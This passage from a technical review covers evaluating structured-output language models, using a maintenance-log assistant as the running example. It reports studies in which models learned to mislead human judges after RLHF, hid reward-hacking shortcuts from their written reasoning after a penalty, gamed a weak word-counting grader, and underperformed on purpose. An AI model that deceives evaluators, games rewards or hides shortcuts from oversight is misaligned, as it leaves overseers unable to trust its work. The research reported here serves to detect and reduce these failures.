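| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 37.6 |

GLM-4.7 got more values correct than any other model. The best scores fell to 67.2% on text extracted from scanned documents and to 23.7% on transcripts of meetings, where the relevant facts were spread through long conversations. In one meeting, the target market was aged "15 to 35 years", but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error nobody could spot without the transcript.

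The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the number of harmful errors. Values had to match the reference exactly, so "United States" was wrong when the reference was "American", and lists had to be in the same order. The paper's main example requires a free-text "reasoning" field, which a model could word correctly in many ways without matching the reference. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%. They also turned reasoning off where they could, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose model Interfaze-Beta is in the ranking, but the gap between validity and accuracy appears for every model.

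Enforcing the schema had little effect on the accuracy of the values. When Singh and colleagues tested three models on the meeting transcripts, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Ray found a much larger effect with small models.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between form and content when six models filled in schemas from 35 PDF documents. On sports results, 90% of responses were valid, but only 12.5% of fields passed. The field score is strict, because a nested list of athletes counts as one field and can fail even if most of its values are right. Across all the documents, 72.9% of the fields in valid responses passed.

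Ferguson and colleagues also found that the guarantee of valid output has limits, though these failures are at least visible. When they switched on the providers' structured output modes, the share of valid responses fell from 51% to 37%, partly because all the providers rejected the résumé schema as too complex. On financial reports with a 369-field schema, no model produced valid output with structured output on or off.

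Their scoring separates omissions from hallucinations, and a developer should do the same. An omission leaves out a value that the document contains, while a hallucination supplies one that it does not. If the cause of the vibration is unknown and the log assistant writes "Nothing relevant", it has omitted the fact that the cause is unknown. If it names a worn bearing as the cause, it has invented a fact, and that error is more likely to lead someone to order an unnecessary part.

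### Preference training is missing from these tests

None of these experiments compares a model trained on exemplars with one trained on preferences. Ahmed and colleagues used only SFT, and the others tested existing models. The results therefore show that rigid formats can hide errors, but not that training on exemplars causes more silent errors than preference optimisation.

Two other studies add DPO to a model already trained on structured output, though neither reports a silent error rate. In *MeXtract*, Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) trained models to extract details of datasets from scientific papers. They made the rejected response in each pair by breaking the JSON, changing the format or violating a length limit. Some of these changes produced wrong values, such as a year outside the permitted range, but a program could detect all of them. The DPO pairs therefore included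 no plausible wrong values in a valid format, which are the errors a parser misses.

*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a model that decides whether a text is polarising and answers in a structured format. The researchers built preference pairs from the SFT model's own responses:

| Training | Polarising texts missed | Other texts wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
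| SFT | 158 | 137 | 295 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 |

DPO mainly replaced one kind of mistake with another, and with the larger set of pairs it also increased the total number of mistakes. A validity score would not reveal the change, because a wrong label fits the format as well as a right one. After preference training, a developer should recount each kind of error as well as the total.

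### What a developer should report

Ray recommends reporting four numbers: schema validity, answer accuracy, the share of responses that work when a program uses them, and the share that are valid but wrong. With refusals and Usman's test for invented values added, a report on the log assistant could contain the following:

| Measurement | What to count |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Correct, silently wrong, unparseable and refused responses to questions that the log answers |
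| Errors by field | Wrong lines, unsupported answers and missed gaps |
| Invented answers | Questions with no answer in the log for which the model still cites a line or gives a cause |
| Whole responses | Responses in which every field is right |
| Cost | Silent errors and visible failures, each multiplied by its price |

Whole responses need their own accuracy figure because small error rates in individual fields add up. If each of the five fields is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only 77% of responses have all five right.

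The developer needs to check whether each response is both valid and correct. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) defines output accuracy as task accuracy multiplied by JSON validity. This gives the exact share of responses that are both if each response scores 0 or 1 on each measure and the developer multiplies the scores before averaging. Multiplying the two averages instead can give a very different answer. In Ray's logic problems, 36.8% of answers were correct and 33.3% of responses were valid when the prompt requested JSON. The product is 12.3%, but 27.2% of responses were both correct and valid. In arithmetic, the product is 10.6%, but only 3.3% of responses were both.

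A script can produce most of the unanswerable test questions. For example, if the answer to a question is on line 19 of a log, the script deletes that line from a copy and gives the model the same question with the edited copy. The model should now write "None" in the "Source line" field. An engineer still has to confirm that no other line gives the answer, but this is much faster than writing new questions. The question with the original log serves as a control, because a model that always writes "None" would fail it.

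The developer can also make some silent errors visible by asking for the same information twice. If the "Evidence" field has to quote a few words from the cited line, a program can check that those words appear there. A response that quotes line 19 but cites line 23 would fail the check. One that both quotes and cites the wrong line would still pass, so the developer still needs to measure silent errors. None of these studies tested this check.

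A visible failure can also conceal another. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, examined 681 responses that failed because the model had wrapped its JSON in formatting marks. After Verma removed the marks, only 48.0% were valid, and most of the others broke a length limit. The original error message had not mentioned the limit, so a model given that message as feedback had no indication of what else to fix. Verma did not check whether the valid responses were correct.

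The test should use the exact version of the model that people will use. Ahmed and colleagues compressed their plain-words model to run in a web browser. Its accuracy was 88.2%, the same as the server version's, but its answers differed on 13 of the 1,357 tickets. Two correct answers had become wrong and two wrong ones had become correct, so only a comparison of individual tickets revealed the changes. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy under an enforced format depended on which software ran the model.

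Small tests measure the rate of silent errors imprecisely. If the log assistant makes 4 silent errors on the 90 questions with prepared answers, the measured rate is 4.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. At $20 an error, silent errors could cost roughly $350 to $2,200 per 1,000 questions. Results also vary between training runs. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated one of their training runs with the same settings, accuracy changed by 1.5 points on Qwen and 4.9 on LFM2. A difference of that size between two formats, each trained only once, could therefore be due to chance.

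## Checking whether a polished format misleads people and model graders

People and model graders can detect many of the errors that a parser can't, but a polished response makes them easier to miss. A technician could open the log and see that line 23 doesn't explain why the pump stopped, but has little reason to check when every field in the response is filled in. Both training methods can make this problem worse, since a model can copy a confident style from exemplars without the knowledge behind it, and preference training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

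### Imitating a confident style

In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on nearly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

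Factual tests gave a very different result. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions:

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model (%) | 13-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on varied conversations lowered accuracy, although some of that drop may come from the format. The test accepted only exact matches, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational style of the training data conflicted with the style the benchmarks required. Still, training on varied conversations did not improve accuracy on any benchmark they tried.

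The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained one 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when it answered a second time, 83%. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

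Later work suggests that this conclusion is too broad. As described earlier, Li and colleagues raised a maths average by 12 points using reasoning exemplars from a stronger model, so imitation can teach more than style. The narrow training in the bottom row of the table also worked well, and the log assistant's task is narrow. The lesson about evaluation still holds, because the raters' impressions did not match the models' accuracy. A developer who judges the log assistant by reading a few tidy responses could also mistake good formatting for accuracy.

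### Exemplars that contain facts the model does not know

Imitation might also teach a model to invent facts. If an exemplar states something the model cannot know, the training rewards it for answering without grounds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2 with questions it had to answer from memory, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation.

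They first measured what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the known facts into three groups by how reliably the model produced them. They then fine-tuned the model on one group at a time and tested it on new questions.

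| Facts in the training set | All test questions, training stopped early (%) | All test questions, after 50 passes (%) | Questions the model reliably knew, after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Barely known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The last column gives the strongest evidence of harm. Before fine-tuning, the model's most probable answer to these questions was correct with every prompt. After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model got 44% of the questions wrong, even though none of these questions were in the training set.

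The damage depends on how long training lasts, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed training sets, Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples had almost no effect if training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Over the whole of training, accuracy fitted a simple formula:

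$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set therefore causes a drop of about 0.8 percentage points. Removing the unknown examples also prevented most of the harm.

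*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two related studies that suggest how the harm spreads. One found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training data answered unknown ones. The other found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also notes that most of this research used questions answered from memory.

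The log assistant differs because it can read its facts in the log, so an exemplar that cites line 19 doesn't require the model to memorise anything. The risk comes from engineers who know more than the log records. If the engineer who replaced the bearing remembers that it was worn and writes this in the exemplar, the model learns to name causes that the log doesn't contain. A reviewer should therefore check each exemplar using only the log. The first of the related findings also supports including exemplars whose response is that the log doesn't contain the answer, since the model may respond the same way to other questions the log can't answer. With only 90 exemplars, a developer may be tempted to make many passes through them, and should track accuracy on separate questions while doing so.

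Gekhman and colleagues tested only SFT. They suggested that preference methods such as DPO might also introduce new facts, but left that for later research.

### Graders that favour lists and bold text

Preference training has a different weakness. The model learns from judgements, so it also learns from any bias in them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much graders care about formatting. They took model responses that contained a feature such as bold text, removed the feature and left everything else the same. They then asked each grader to choose between the two versions. A grader that ignores formatting should pick each version about half the time. They used 200 pairs for each feature:

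| Grader | Chose the version with bold (%) | Chose the version with a list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50.0 |

All of these graders except GPT-4 Turbo are open models that developers can use to score responses. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured emojis, links, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, each at least 80% of the time. These preferences are far too strong for a grader that is supposed to judge content, although some preference for lists is reasonable because they can make a response easier to read. Bold text sometimes led GPT-4 to choose the response with worse content. These graders are old, and their scores do not show how a current one would do. The test is cheap enough for a developer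 to run on any grader before relying on it.

The evidence on people is weaker. In nearly 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The preferred responses were also more likely to contain exclamation marks. But the responses differed in content too, and people may have preferred the longer ones because their content was better. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for formatting was generally stronger than people's.

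A small amount of biased data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, then added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response preferred. Adding 0.7% of such pairs for bold text raised the reward model's preference for it from 57.5% to 88.0%. For lists, adding 0.14% raised the preference from 51.0% to 71.5%. The full set had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

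The label-deletion pairs suggested earlier for the template are built in the same way. If the developer includes them in the training data for a reward model that also judges content, that model may learn to give high scores to any response with all its labels, even one that cites the wrong line. A program can check the labels instead, so the developer doesn't need to train the reward model on these pairs.

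Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO increased the model's use of bold text and lists with all four reward models, including the one trained without formatted examples. The bias grew more when the researchers repeatedly generated new responses, scored them and trained the model again. Formatting is easier to change than quality, so a model trained on its own scored responses tends to learn the formatting first.

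Deleting the formatted examples was a poor remedy because it removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. A better method was to give the reward model separate outputs for quality and format, and to penalise any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other judgements. A simpler precaution is to have graders score each quality separately. Comparisons from a dataset whose graders rated helpfulness, truthfulness and two other qualities individually showed less formatting bias than comparisons where graders gave one overall preference, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the separate scores were the reason.

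### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A biased grader may choose the wrong response. More seriously, training on its choices may produce errors that people are less likely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this. The starting models had already been trained with SFT, so the experiment compares imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

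In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. In programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

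They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge responses to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each response and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. A correct judgement earned more money than a wrong one.

| Measurement | Questions, task reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
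| Change in responses judged correct (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgements, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong responses accepted, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task reward, the readers did worse than chance. The last row is the most useful for comparing models because it uses only questions that both versions got wrong, so a higher figure means the errors became more convincing, regardless of how many there were.

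Reduced effort by the judges does not explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the responses had changed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the starting model's, which sometimes contradicted themselves and so revealed the error. Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. In one case, a judge accepted a wrong answer because the trained model supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and some passed every test a student wrote.

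These findings are a reason to be cautious about the log assistant's "Evidence" field, which can make a wrong response look well supported. A technician may confirm that line 23 exists and that the response reports it accurately, without noticing that the line describes the repair rather than the stop.

The experiment is limited evidence against preference optimisation. It used models with about 7 billion parameters, an older form of reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and no template. A program computed the reward for the programming task, so a weak automatic check can cause the same problem as a hurried annotator. When the researchers rewarded the models for being truly correct, accuracy rose and wrong responses misled people far less often, which shows that the fault was in what the reward measured. For the log assistant, this is a reason to let annotators open the log and take the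 time they need, even though it makes each comparison more expensive.

### Penalising what a model writes about its own shortcuts

Fields such as "Not established" are useful only if the model fills them in honestly. A reward can discourage that, as Google found with a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did not feed into any released model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning.

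During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the two measures can be combined, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

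The cause was a reward penalty, so the result doesn't show whether imitating exemplars has the same effect. But comparisons could put similar pressure on the log assistant. If annotators tend to reject responses that list gaps in the evidence, because those responses look less helpful, preference training may teach the model to write "Nothing relevant" and still guess at a cause. No one has tested for this effect in a response template, but the annotation guidelines should still instruct people to prefer responses that state real gaps.

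### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach of asking the model for a second response, called a confession, and rewarding that response only for honesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a format in which the model first lists the objectives a good response should have met and assesses whether its original response met each one. It then lists uncertainties and conflicts, such as ambiguous instructions or judgement calls. Admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the original response.

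The argument that this encourages honesty depends on which option is easiest. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Trying to fool the grader then earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can usually point to how it did so. Honesty earns more if the confession grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time. The argument can therefore hold even if the confession grader is as easy to fool as the main one.

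An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supported this. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different number of words. As training went on, the grader detected fewer failures in the main responses. The same grader scored the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising, to nearly 100%. The bracketed numbers looked like proof, and a "Source line" field can mislead a grader in the same way.

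In follow-up tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, trained models were more likely than untrained ones to admit what they had done and list it as a failed objective. When a model had nothing to confess, training made little difference. Results got worse in a test for deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to avoid a high score.

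The most important limit for the log assistant is that models were less likely to confess honestly when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved intentionally. If the model misreads the log and cites line 23, it may report just as confidently that line 23 supports the answer. A confession seems more likely to reveal that the model made up a cause to fill a field. Barak and colleagues add that the rigid structure may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, and that a confession reports a failure only after it happens. A monitoring model often did worse when they gave it confessions instead of written reasoning, though many of those tests looked for hidden influences on an answer rather than misconduct.

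A developer can use part of this idea without reinforcement learning. The "Not established" and "Confidence" fields are also self-reports, but in an ordinary comparison the grader makes one judgement about the whole response, so a dishonest "Not established" entry can be rewarded because the answer is convincing. Scoring the two fields separately, against the log, would at least show whether they are honest.

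### A review procedure for the log assistant

The studies suggest checking whether formatting changes the scores that graders give and whether it changes how many errors people catch. Neither the exact procedure nor the numbers below come from a published experiment.

**Scoring with the formatting removed.** A script makes a second copy of each test response, turning the labels, bold text and lists into ordinary sentences. For example, "Source line: 19" becomes "The evidence is on line 19." Graders then score whether the content is correct, and each person sees only one copy of a response. Readability needs a separate score because the labels are meant to improve it.

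A model grader can choose between the two copies directly, as in the tests of lists and bold text. The grader should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever copy comes first. With 200 pairs, an unbiased grader would choose the formatted copy between about 43% and 57% of the time. With the log assistant's 60 main test questions, the range widens to about 37% to 63%, still narrow enough to reveal a bias as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's preference for lists. A grader whose choices fall outside the range should score only the plain copies.

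**Planting errors.** An engineer starts with responses known to be correct and changes one detail in each:

| Planted error | Correct entry | Changed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong line | Source line: 19 | Source line: 23 |
| Invented cause | Its vibration went over the limit | A worn bearing pushed its vibration over the limit |
| Hidden gap | The cause of the vibration | Nothing relevant |
| Wrong date | A stop on 17 March | A stop on 21 March |

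The developer puts the same content into each format being compared, such as the full template and a plain paragraph, and adds an equal number of unchanged responses. Reviewers see each question only once, in one of the formats, with the log open and about as much time as a technician would have at work. They decide whether the response is correct and, if not, mark the error, since rejecting a response for the wrong reason shouldn't count as catching the error.

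The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers find. Readers need to consider it alongside the false alarm rate, the share of correct responses that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Half the responses in the test contain errors, far more than in normal use, so reviewers will probably be more alert than technicians and catch more errors than technicians would. The comparison between formats can still be fair.

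A developer can then combine the catch rate $c$ with the silent error rate $S$ from the previous section to estimate the share of responses with errors that nobody notices:

$$U = S\,(1 - c)$$

Suppose the template produces silent errors in 4% of responses and reviewers catch 30% of them, while plain paragraphs produce silent errors in 5% of responses and reviewers catch 60%. Reviewers then miss errors in 2.8% of the template responses and 2.0% of the plain ones, so plain paragraphs are safer even though they contain more errors. If there are enough cases, the developer should also calculate the catch rate for each type of error.

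Testing two formats, each with 60 planted errors and 60 correct responses, takes 240 judgements. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with the task reward, people caught 59% of wrong responses before training and 35% after. With 60 planted errors per format, a 24-point difference like that would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 41 points, or wider if a few reviewers made most of the judgements. At $10 each, the judgements would cost $2,400, but the earlier budget has only about $500 left after paying for the test answers. Technicians who will use the assistant could review the responses as part of a trial instead, which would also give more realistic results than hiring reviewers.

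Planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, particularly after preference training. The developer should therefore also collect real errors, by finding test questions that both the SFT model and the preference-trained model got wrong, and show each reviewer only one model's response to each question. If reviewers accept the preference-trained model's errors more often, preference training has made the model's errors more convincing, even if it has also improved overall accuracy. A model grader can judge the same responses at little cost, and the developer can use its catch rate to decide whether it can replace some of the human reviewers.
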